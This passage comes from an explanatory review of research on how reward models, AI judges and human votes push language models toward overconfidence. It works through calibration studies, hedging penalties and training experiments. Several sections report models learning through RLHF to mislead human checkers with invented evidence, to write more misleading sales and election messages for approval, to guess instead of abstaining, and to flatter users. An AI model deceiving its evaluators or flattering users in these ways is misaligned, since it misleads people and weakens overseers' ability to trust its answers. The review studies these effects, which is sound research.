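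When the opening expressed strong certainty, participants relied on the AI 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Participants also relied on hedged openings more in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedging is more common in Japanese and so is a weaker sign of how much the speaker knows. If votes follow the same pattern, a hedge would lose a model fewer votes in Japanese than in English.

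Participants relied even more on plain openings such as "The answer is" than on ones that expressed strong certainty. A model trained to win users' trust might therefore drop any mention of confidence, as in the flat answer about Yangon. Researchers who look for overconfidence only in phrases like "I'm certain" would miss this.

Rathi and colleagues also estimated how often people would rely on wrong answers. When they prompted GPT-4o to express confidence on multiple-choice exam questions, it was wrong in 11% of the English answers that expressed strong certainty and 15% of the Japanese ones. Multiplying these error rates by how often people relied on such answers gives an estimated risk of 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The calculation combines two sets of questions and assumes that people trust right and wrong answers equally, but people who saw the full answers might catch some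 of the mistakes.

An AI's certainty also affects how sure people are of their own decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 200 people rated their confidence about a quarter of a point higher, on a seven-point scale, when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. Whether the AI was right made a difference of only about 0.14 points.

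Wrong answers can also make people less willing to admit ignorance. In one study in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), 310 people answered questions and could consult an AI whose advice was always wrong. Having that option nearly eliminated their willingness to suspend judgement, and in later studies, paying people for accuracy did not restore it. The experiment didn't vary how confident the AI sounded, so it shows only the effect of having an answer available.

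A hedge is useful if it makes people doubt wrong answers more than right ones, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises a comparison of confident answers with ones that began "I'm not sure". The hedge made users less confident and less likely to accept the AI's answer, but no more accurate, presumably because they also rejected some right answers. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites more favourable findings from earlier work. In one, first-person hedges reduced reliance on incorrect suggestions. In another, users who saw such cues were more likely to check the information themselves.

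### Choosing which AI to use

The studies of trust in single answers can't show which answer would win a head-to-head contest, because people may trust an answer less and still vote for it. A user who sees "I'm not sure" may look up the answer, find that the doubt was justified, and prefer the model that gave the warning. A user may also be suspicious of a very confident answer but find it more satisfying than a vague one. In two experiments from 2026, people did choose between AI systems, but the systems differed in how much they flattered and agreed with the user, not in how confident they sounded.

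In one study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026), 500 participants had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. They chose the sycophantic AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it had given the most useful advice.

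In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found no such preference for extra sycophancy. Their 1,510 participants each faced ten of 30 decision problems, including investing money, forecasting a company's earnings and estimating someone's taxes. They first said which way they were leaning. For some problems they then talked for a few minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to make them feel more confident in that leaning. For the rest they decided without AI. Both chatbots ran on either GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o.

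After each conversation, participants said whether they wanted to use the same chatbot or a different one in a later conversation. Their choice took effect only for a randomly selected 1% of participants. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and fewer wanted to use it again, although the evidence for this last difference was weak.

The two findings may be compatible. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was already somewhat sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's initial leaning. People may like agreement only up to a point. The tasks also differed, and an agreeable partner is probably more appealing in casual conversation than when money depends on a good decision.

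People's preference for confidence may also level off. Rathi and colleagues cite an experiment by Xu, Song and Lee (2025) in which people trusted an AI more when it expressed a medium level of uncertainty. If votes followed the same pattern, contests would eventually stop rewarding extra confidence, but this could happen only well above the level that a model's accuracy justifies.

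## Tests of reward models and AI judges

Researchers can test a reward model or an AI judge far more thoroughly than they can test a person. In the usual test, or audit, they take an answer and write a second version that differs only in how sure it sounds or how long it is. For example, they might compare "The answer is Naypyidaw" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Naypyidaw." They record which version scores higher and repeat this over many questions. If one wording keeps winning, the content can't be the reason. Experiments like Hosking and colleagues' can't separate the effects of wording and content as cleanly, because the cautious answers also differed in content.

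### A penalty on doubt or a taste for certainty?

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) ran an early audit of a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They paired questions about capital cities with replies that opened in 30 common ways. Plain replies, such as "It's ...", scored 4.03 on average. Replies that stressed certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain it's ...", scored 0.82, and hedged replies scored −1.86. At these scores, the Bradley–Terry formula would give a plain reply a 99.7% chance of beating a hedged one and a 96% chance of beating one that stressed certainty.

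A scorer could favour confident answers by rating expressions of certainty above plain statements ("I'm certain it's Yangon" over "It's Yangon") or by rating hedged answers below them ("I think it's Yangon" under "It's Yangon"). The OpenAssistant model scored hedged answers much lower than plain statements, but did not score expressions of certainty any higher.

The comparisons behind the reward model show a similar but much weaker pattern. Zhou and colleagues searched the datasets its developers had used and found hedges in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly rarer in chosen texts, at 2.72% against 2.95%. In direct comparisons, hedged text won 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than emphatic text. The pattern may be weaker partly because a long answer can contain a single hedge among many other sentences, while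 the hedged replies in the audit contained little besides the hedge.

Annotators may also have had good reason to reject hedged answers. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine language models exam questions, answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time and hedged ones only 32%. An annotator who marks down hedged answers will therefore mark down many errors. But a reward model that learns to penalize all hedging will also penalize correct answers that are hedged, and wrong answers where the hedge is a useful warning.

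Penalizing a language model for expressing doubt would train it to stop hedging, but not to say "I'm certain". Users might still treat its plain statements as if they expressed certainty. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on explicit expressions of certainty, and on hedged statements only about 10% of the time.

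*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that AI judges preferred neutral wording to wording that stressed certainty when they compared how well answers followed instructions. The effect of hedges depended on the task. Hedges swayed GPT-4o's judgments of answers to factual questions, but it was the most robust of the five judges on instruction-following.

### Newer reward models still mark down hedges

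*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) retested the OpenAssistant model, which dates from 2023, alongside four newer reward models, three from Skywork and one from the Allen Institute for AI. One of the Skywork models led a public ranking of reward models at the time. The test used about 27,000 questions with known answers, from school mathematics to graduate-level subjects. The hedge was always "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...".

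Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model that can do the task should rank the four possible answers like this:

right and plain ≥ right but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and plain

A hedge makes a right answer slightly less useful, but it makes a wrong answer less harmful because it warns the reader. None of the five reward models ranked answers accordingly. The table shows how much each model's accuracy (how often it scored a right answer above a wrong one) fell when the right answer was hedged. The last two columns show how often a hedged wrong answer scored higher than the same answer stated plainly, before and after a correction that Fein and colleagues devised. These figures are simple averages over four sets of questions, and an ideal reward model would be well above 50%.

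| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged | Hedged wrong answer wins, before | Hedged wrong answer wins, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 9 points | 34% | 46% |
| Skywork (Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters) | 31 points | 5% | 60% |
| Skywork (Qwen, 8 billion) | 23 points | 13% | 64% |
| Skywork (Llama, 8 billion) | 27 points | 5% | 60% |
| Allen Institute (Llama, 8 billion) | 23 points | 26% | 70% |

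The average loss was 22.6 percentage points. In mathematics, the top-ranked Skywork model scored a hedged right answer above a plain wrong one only 27% of the time. OpenAssistant's loss was smaller because it picked the right answer only about half the time even without hedges, so it had little accuracy to lose. The one clear exception was on a set of general-knowledge questions, where the Allen Institute's model preferred hedged wrong answers 63% of the time.

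The penalty for hedging hardly depended on whether the reward model ranked the answers correctly. On questions where the top-ranked model ranked the unhedged answers correctly, it scored the right answer higher without the hedge than with it 98% of the time. On questions where it got the ranking wrong, the figure was 94%. Training on scores like these would lead a language model to drop its hedges on all questions, not just those it usually gets right.

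This hedge may exaggerate how much reward models penalize uncertainty in general, because it expresses self-doubt. Gaertig and Simmons's participants also disliked self-doubt, but they were happy with advisers who gave a percentage. Fein and colleagues tried one other format, adapted from a test by Leng and colleagues, in which each answer ended with a low, medium or high confidence label. They checked whether the label that earned the highest score matched the reward model's accuracy. The correlation ranged from zero for OpenAssistant to 0.35 for the top-ranked Skywork model, where 1 would be perfect, so some reward models do link confidence to accuracy, but only loosely.

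### Developers can remove some biases, or overshoot

Reward models' bias toward long answers has quickly reversed in some newer models. Fein and colleagues took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model pad them to an average of 477 words. OpenAssistant's model chose the correct solution over an incorrect one 50% of the time when the correct one was short and 84% of the time when it was padded. Padding had the opposite effect on the newer models, lowering the rate from 81% to 56% for the Allen Institute's model and from 85% to 71% for the larger Qwen-based Skywork model. Their developers had selected training data to remove the usual preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

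Extra length probably doesn't explain the penalty on hedges. The hedge adds only seven words, and OpenAssistant's model penalised it despite rewarding length.

Fein and colleagues' correction works inside the reward model. Before it produces a score, a reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers. They averaged these lists over hedged answers and over plain ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from every answer:

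h′ = h − (p · h)p

Here h is the answer's list of numbers, p is the hedging direction scaled to length 1, and p · h measures how far h extends in that direction. The reward model computes its score from h′ instead of h.

This nearly eliminated the average loss of accuracy without reducing average accuracy on a general test of reward models. The remaining preference also became more sensible, with the top-ranked model now preferring the plain version of a right answer 65% of the time on questions it ranked correctly and 39% of the time on those it got wrong. The model already had this information about accuracy, but the penalty on doubt had hidden it.

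When Fein and colleagues used this method to try to remove the tendency to reward agreement with the user, they couldn't reduce agreement with users' mistakes without also losing useful agreement or causing other problems. Removing too much can also backfire. With the confidence labels, full removal raised one Skywork model's correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 but cut the top-ranked model's from 0.35 to 0.13.

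### Why a biased score may not produce a biased model

An audit can reveal a bias in the scorer, but not how a language model trained on those scores will behave. Fein and colleagues didn't train one, and they note that the starting model, the training algorithm and the way developers sample answers could all affect the result.

Their audit also calls for caution because it mostly counts how often plain wording wins, whereas the effect of training depends on how much it wins by. Suppose a language model initially hedges half the time, and developers train it with the penalty weight of 0.1 used in an earlier example. If plain wording always scores 0.1 higher, training cuts hedging from 50% to 27%. If it always scores 1 higher, hedging practically disappears. In an audit, plain wording would win 100% of the time in both cases.

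Reward models also use very different scales. On the general test, the average gap between good and bad answers was 20.2 for one of the Skywork models and 2.8 for the Allen Institute's model. A 1-point penalty for hedging would be minor on the first scale and serious on the second, and its effect on training would depend on how the developers rescaled the scores.

### Does comparing answers make the bias worse?

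Audits of reward models provide little evidence about the head-to-head format, because a reward model learns from comparisons but scores each answer alone. An AI judge can either compare two answers or score each one alone. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) compared these two methods in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* to test whether the head-to-head format itself adds to the bias.

The study used 400 prompts whose instructions a program could check. One asked for a summary of how to pay taxes, in exactly three paragraphs, with certain keywords and some bullet points. GPT-4 wrote answers that followed every instruction, then rewrote them to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Four Llama and Qwen models judged the answers and were told to consider only whether each one followed the formatting instructions. They compared answers in both orders, with ties allowed, and separately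 scored each answer from 1 to 7. All the answers followed the instructions equally well, so the correct verdict was always a tie.

A second test used existing answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions. Tripathi and colleagues recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, had another model rewrite the losing answer without changing its facts, and asked the judge to choose again. They counted a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer. The table gives the results for assertive rewrites, along with the ties from the first test.

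| Judge | Ties, comparing | Ties, scoring | Flips, comparing | Flips, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 2% | 85% | 33% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 3% | 93% | 43% | 7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 7% | 87% | 41% | 11% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 7% | 88% | 26% | 9% |

On average, an irrelevant change in style flipped about 35% of comparisons but only 9% of the verdicts based on scores. This gap doesn't prove that comparing answers makes judges more biased, because flip rates can differ between formats even when the bias is the same.

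Suppose a judge thinks one answer is better than another by 0 to 2 marks, with every gap equally likely, and always adds 0.3 marks for assertive wording. If the judge compares the answers directly, making the worse one assertive reverses the verdict when the gap is below 0.3, which happens 15% of the time. If the judge scores them separately in whole marks, the worse answer moves ahead only about 2% of the time, because rounding usually hides such a small change. Over many answers, however, assertive wording still raises the average score by 0.3 marks, so training on those scores would reward assertiveness just as much as before.

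Tripathi and colleagues' method allowed fractional scores, but most of their equal-quality pairs still tied exactly, so rounding probably played some part. A fairer measure would be how much assertive wording raised the average score. The ties suggest the rise was small. If 88% of pairs tied and the rest differed by one mark, the average could have risen by at most 0.12 marks. Even a small rise isn't conclusive, because an answer that already has 7 out of 7 can't gain anything from assertive wording.

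The flip rates also may not measure assertiveness alone. They were almost identical for assertive, wordy and flattering rewrites, at 35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9%. The judges may have liked all three styles equally, or they may have liked answers that a newer model had polished. A neutral rewrite would have helped separate these explanations. The assertive rewrites were also livelier, not only more certain. One turned a plain description of the Arctic climate into an invitation to "step into the realm of extreme cold".

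A third test gives better evidence because one answer was actually worse. Tripathi and colleagues compared an answer that followed all three instructions with one that broke one, two or three of them. Before either answer was rewritten, judges generally identified the better one, both when comparing the two directly and when scoring each separately, especially if the other broke several instructions. When the worse answer was rewritten to sound more assertive, judges comparing the two made far more mistakes, particularly if it broke only one or two instructions. Scores remained about as accurate as before. Coarse scoring can't easily explain this result, because the scores were fine enough to tell the answers apart.

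This supports the prediction that the head-to-head format adds to a judge's bias, at least for these AI judges. But the judges were checking formatting, so the test doesn't show how the format affects judgments of confident answers that get a fact wrong. In the earlier example, the predicted difference between the formats was largest for such answers.

Tripathi and colleagues also reworded the answers of the three lowest-ranked of six models to sound more assertive. Those models then rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons and moved less in one based on scores. However, the score-based ranking was wrong even before the rewording, since it placed GPT-4 in the bottom three, below Alpaca-13B, a much weaker model.

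### Comparisons also pick up real differences

Scores have a drawback of their own, which is that judges use them inconsistently. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 AI judgments to find out how reliably a single judge can distinguish between AI systems. With enough questions, luck in the choice of questions averages out, but a judge's personal liking for one system over another does not. This sets a ceiling on reliability:

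ceiling = σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²)

Here σ_s² is the variance between systems that all the judges agree on, and σ_sj² is the variance from judges disagreeing about particular systems. A ceiling of 1 means one judge is enough. If the ceiling is low, even unlimited questions won't make up for having only one judge.

When judges scored answers to MT-Bench questions from 0 to 5, the ceiling was 0.60 for a panel of nine judges and 0.80 for the six most current ones. When four judges instead compared each system's answers with those of a fixed opponent, the ceiling rose to 0.99. The final analysis of this second experiment included only 11 systems, and the true value could plausibly be as low as 0.93. The advantage of comparisons over scoring also depends on the questions and the scoring instructions. With the six current judges, the ceiling for scoring was 0.92 and 0.93 on two other sets of questions.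 On MT-Bench, replacing Anand's general scoring instructions with the benchmark's own raised the ceiling from 0.62 to 0.80 for a matched set of systems, questions and judges.

Anand's result is compatible with Tripathi and colleagues', because reliability measures whether judges agree, not whether they are correct. If every judge favors confident wording to the same degree, that shared bias counts as a difference between systems and makes the judges look more reliable. Comparisons could therefore be both more consistent and more biased. They also add a bias from answer order. The same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so researchers need to test both orders.

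*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI judges of speech responded more to both relevant and irrelevant differences when they compared recordings directly. All five judges that could compare recordings tended to prefer a version that was louder but otherwise identical, which won 58% of the time on average. One of these judges gave the two versions identical scores when it heard them separately. Another judge's scores barely changed when a recording had a second of silence added at each end, but the padded version won only 7% of direct comparisons. The added silence may be a fair reason to prefer the other recording, but volume isn't.

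Greater sensitivity can also mean forcing a choice between nearly equal answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models judge pairs of good answers to 29 tasks, 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority, and on one task 56% did. The order of the answers varied, which probably caused some of this inconsistency. The judges still picked winners although their average scores for the two answers differed by less than 0.4 on a ten-point scale.

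About 45% of the variance in Yagubyan's scores came from the same judge scoring the same answer differently, so a single score could easily be off by a whole mark. Setting the judges to answer as predictably as possible reduced the share of minority verdicts to 3% for one judge and 8% for the other.

Unlike Tripathi and colleagues' flips, these random reversals favour neither confident nor hedged answers, and they average out over many comparisons. A small but consistent preference for confident wording persists, and it matters most when two answers are otherwise close.

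Comparisons therefore favour overconfidence more than scores do only if the effect of confident wording, relative to that of accuracy, is larger in comparisons. Doubling both effects would not change the balance between them. Tripathi and colleagues' third test comes closest to measuring this, and its result favours scores, but it measured adherence to formatting rules rather than factual accuracy.

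### Where AI judges and people disagree

Developers often use AI judges as a cheap substitute for human ones, which works only if they have similar tastes. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, compared six AI judges with people on a random sample of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and on a second benchmark where people had rated answers one at a time. They modelled an AI judge's opinion of an answer as

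β × human opinion + γ × feature of the answer

with one γ for each feature, such as its length. A positive γ means that the AI judge likes the feature more than people do, and a negative one means that it likes it less.

On both benchmarks, people favoured long answers more than any of the six AI judges did, though the judges may have favoured them too. On Chatbot Arena, people also gave more credit for creative and engaging answers, while AI judges gave more for bold text. A developer who used an AI judge to choose between versions of a model might therefore end up with shorter answers and more bold text than arena voters would like. Confidence doesn't appear among the significant differences, so these results don't show whether people or AI judges are more easily swayed by it.

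Maia Polo and colleagues used existing answers and didn't vary one feature at a time, so the real cause could be something that tends to accompany length. In Huo and colleagues' controlled experiment with speech, the gap between people and AI judges depended on the feature. AI judges preferred a fuller sentence to a concise one with the same meaning 71% of the time, compared with 55% for human listeners, but people chose the louder recording slightly more often than AI judges did.

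The subject of the prompt may matter too. Maia Polo and colleagues found no significant differences between people and AI judges on technical prompts alone, although the smaller sample made differences harder to detect.

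## Training experiments: do models become overconfident?

The most direct evidence of what training does to a model's confidence comes from comparing the same model before and after it.

### Calibration before and after training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains an early comparison of this kind. OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training, which turns a model that has only learned to predict text into a chatbot and includes RLHF. OpenAI took the probability that GPT-4 gave to each of the letters A to D as its confidence in that answer. Before post-training, these probabilities closely matched how often the model was right. Post-training made the match significantly worse.

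The loss of calibration may have had nothing to do with judges preferring confidence. Suppose a model gives answer A a 70% chance of being right and answer B a 30% chance. If it picks each answer with those probabilities, it is well calibrated and right 58% of the time. If it always picks A, it is right 70% of the time. Any training that rewards right answers will therefore push the probability of picking A towards 100%, which ruins this kind of calibration even if no judge sees an expression of confidence. The model might still be able to report 70% confidence if asked.

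Letter probabilities are also a poor guide to how confidently a model words its answers. The same report notes that RLHF made GPT-4 much better at telling facts from tempting falsehoods but sometimes left models hedging too much.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a better idea of which training stage harms calibration. It compares three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model: one trained only to predict text, one also trained on example conversations, and one then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper measures confidence as the share of the model's probability that goes to answers with the same meaning. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The paper attributes this to the training targets, which work like proper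 scoring rules in the earlier stages but not in DPO. This suggests that preference training harms calibration, at least in one family of models, but the comparison didn't include a version trained on marks for individual answers.

Researchers usually summarise miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. For the invented model in the first section, with gaps of 0, 7 and 18 points in bands of equal size, the error is 8.3 points. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports much larger errors for real models after post-training. GPT-4o's error was 21.2 points, and a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with DPO had an error of 25.2 points on medical exam questions.

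### Training can make wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how training a model affects the people who judge its answers. They trained a small Llama model to answer questions about long passages and to argue for its answers. Thirty-five paid readers then had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. They could see the passage and earned a bonus for choosing correctly. In a separate test, ten students had ten minutes to check programs written by a coding model.

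For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One learned from people's ratings of single answers, and the other from head-to-head votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. These tests resembled the checks the students tended to write. The table covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

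| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong answers people accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Ratings of single answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Head-to-head votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but readers approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers afterward. Readers used their full three minutes on answers from both before and after training, so they weren't trying less hard.

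The trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. In one example about academic publishing, both the untrained and trained versions began with "I think Answer B is right". The untrained version then gave a vague argument, while the trained one cited invented statistics, which a reader mentioned as a reason to agree. Training made the answer more persuasive but did not change the hedge "I think", so a researcher who counted only hedges would have missed the difference.

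As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models to give correct answers, using the answer key and the full set of tests to set the reward. These models became more accurate and misled people far less. On the reading questions, their arguments were often so unconvincing that readers chose "not sure". Reinforcement learning therefore didn't have to produce misleading answers, but it did when the reward had the same weaknesses as hurried judges.

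### How training passes on a reward model's bias

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, studied the confidence that models state in words. They asked two publicly available models to answer common-sense questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings varied widely before preference training but clustered near the top of the scale afterwards, whether the training used a separate reward model or DPO.

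To find out why, Leng and colleagues took pairs of good and bad answers from a standard test of reward models and added a random confidence rating to each answer. Reward models scored the same answer higher with a high rating (7 to 10) than with a low one (0 to 3), even if the answer was bad. They picked the bad answer much more often than before when it had a high rating and the good answer had a low one.

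They then tried two changes to the standard training algorithm, which is called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. Each comparison now supplies four examples, because both the preferred and the rejected answer appear once with high confidence and once with low confidence. The reward model's penalty for each comparison is

−log P(preferred answer wins with high confidence rather than low) − log P(rejected answer wins with low confidence rather than high)

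Both probabilities come from the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward model learns to like confidence in good answers and doubt in bad ones.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. It removes the stated confidence from an answer, scores what remains, and compares the result with a running average of recent scores:

reward = score + 2 × (score − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

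Confidence here runs from 0 to 1. If an answer scores 1 above the average, claiming full confidence adds 1 to the reward and claiming zero confidence subtracts 1. If it scores 1 below the average, the effects reverse. Neither method requires knowing whether an answer is correct.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without writing out its reasoning. Standard RLHF appears twice because Leng and colleagues also ran a version in which some training prompts asked the model to state its confidence, but the reward model was still biased.

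| Training | Calibration error, common-sense questions | Accuracy, common-sense questions | Average calibration error, six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 20.8 points | 72% | 43 points |
| Standard RLHF | 17.3 points | 76% | 41 points |
| Standard RLHF, with requests for confidence | 22.2 points | 77% | 46 points |
| PPO-M | 12.1 points | 77% | 37 points |
| PPO-C | 4.6 points | 77% | 33 points |

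The averages are high partly because of a set of mathematics problems, which every version answered correctly only about one time in ten while expressing near certainty.

Leng and colleagues conclude that standard RLHF made calibration worse, but their figures are less clear. Llama's calibration error fell on four of the six tests, partly because its accuracy rose. For the other model they trained, Mistral 7B, the error rose slightly on the common-sense questions, from 16.3 to 17.7 points. The harm to Llama's calibration is clearer in the version whose prompts asked for confidence, where the error rose on five of the six tests. On the common-sense questions, that version had an accuracy of 77% and an error of 22 points, so it must have claimed nearly 100% confidence on almost every question. The reward model's bias did the most harm when the answers it scored in training included confidence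 ratings.

PPO-M and PPO-C mainly lowered confidence overall, and did much less to separate right answers from wrong ones. Leng and colleagues also calculated how often a right answer had a higher confidence rating than a wrong one, counting ties as half, so that 50% is chance. On the common-sense questions, this was 59% before RLHF and 51% in the version with requests for confidence. It was 56% with PPO-M and 58% with PPO-C, neither better than the model before RLHF.

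The better-calibrated models kept most of the gains from standard RLHF. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions whose results tend to agree with human preferences, standard RLHF raised Llama's score from 10.0 to 14.6. The model scored 14.1 with PPO-M and 13.7 with PPO-C. If this holds more widely, developers could correct the bias without making their models much less likely to win contests, at least where nobody asks the model how sure it is.

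### Competing for customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty customers, voters or readers with different life stories, who each commented on both messages and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate only the message that most of the audience had picked. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The models' prompts included an instruction to stay truthful.

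Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false or unsupported claims. The table shows the results for the second version of the training, including the share of contests each trained model won against its untrained version.

| Task | Model | Contests won | Misleading messages, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
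| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In five of the six cases, misleading messages became more common. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which won more often and were misleading less often. The paper's abstract makes the harm sound larger by reporting relative increases, such as a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, from 2.28% to 2.60%. For sales and elections, it also pairs the gain from one model or training method with the harm from another.

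The gains in popularity carried over to real people, who chose the trained Llama's sales pitch over the untrained one in 520 of 925 comparisons. The harms depended more on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the life stories with demographic profiles, misrepresentation in sales and populist rhetoric in elections still rose on average, but election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media fell slightly.

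The training signal is a contest in that one message wins and the other loses, regardless of the margin. But both messages come from the same model, so it does not compete against a separate rival. The experiment also did not test a version in which the same audience gave each message a score and the model imitated the higher-scoring one. An invented detail that makes a pitch more appealing would probably raise its score too. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to mislead from an audience's approval, but not that the approval has to come from a contest.

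Some of the harm may be a side effect of extra training rather than a result of the audience's choices. El and Zou compared the trained models only with untrained ones, not with models trained on randomly chosen messages. Qwen's sales pitches also became more misleading even though they won hardly any more contests.

A misleading message is also not quite the same as an overconfident one. In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the case's material, while the trained model praised its "soft and flexible silicone material", though the product description didn't mention silicone. This is the same kind of gamble as giving an exact year instead of a decade, and it works because the simulated customers judged the pitches without checking them. El and Zou point out that real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalize invented details.

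### Exams that reward guessing

Models can also learn to guess without preference contests. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who bluff in exams. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining, and developers who choose training methods by test scores will end up with models that guess.

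These exams discourage abstention even more than a head-to-head vote by a careful judge does. Under the voting rules in the first section's example, a model that would be right 30% of the time should abstain against a rival that is right 60% of the time, but in an exam it should always guess.

Part of the problem arises before post-training. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model trained only to predict text will make some false statements about arbitrary facts, even if its training text contains no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training often reduces such errors, so the question is why it doesn't remove more of them.

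In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained more and made far fewer errors, but it ranked below o4-mini on accuracy because it got slightly fewer questions right.

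They also tested a simple way to reduce errors in four leading models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This reduced the number of wrong answers for all four models, but it also reduced the number of right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

Their remedy is to announce a penalty for errors in the question itself. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L*, a model with a chance *p* of being right should answer only if

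p > L / (1 + L)

The threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1 and 75% with a penalty of 3. GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini under rules like these.

Exams explain guessing better than they explain a confident tone. A program that checks only the final answer gives "I think it's Naypyidaw" the same mark as "It's Naypyidaw", so training on its marks doesn't discourage hedging. Training on preferences does if the judges or reward models mark down hedges. A model trained on both could learn from the exams to guess and from the preferences to hide that it is guessing, and you couldn't tell from the finished model alone how much each contributed.

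### Approval without a rival

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and soon withdrew it because it was sycophantic. The company said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its follow-up, *expanding on sycophancy*, explained that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said the changes had weakened its main reward signal.

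A thumbs-up rates a single answer without comparing it to another. If this reward contributed to the problem, a model can learn to put pleasing users ahead of honesty without any head-to-head contest. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and thought the combination might have caused the problem. OpenAI's tests before a release also look at which of two answers users prefer, so the process did include some comparisons. Flattery also differs from overconfidence, although a model that agrees with a user's mistake will often sound surer of it than it should.

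Wen and colleagues' results allow a more direct comparison of the two kinds of feedback. People accepted 24.1 percentage points more wrong answers after a model was trained on ratings of single answers, and 23.5 points more after one was trained on head-to-head votes. The small gap may mean that the format made no large difference, but other differences between the two datasets could have hidden an effect. The ratings came from people who had as much time as they wanted and were judging answers to the same kind of question, while the votes came from anonymous visitors who wrote their own prompts. There were also more than four times as many votes as ratings.

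None of the training experiments described here isolates the effect of the head-to-head format. To do that, researchers would need the same judges to score a set of answers one at a time and also choose between them in pairs. They could then train two copies of a model, one on each kind of judgement, and compare how far each copy's confidence exceeded its accuracy.

### Rewarding honest confidence

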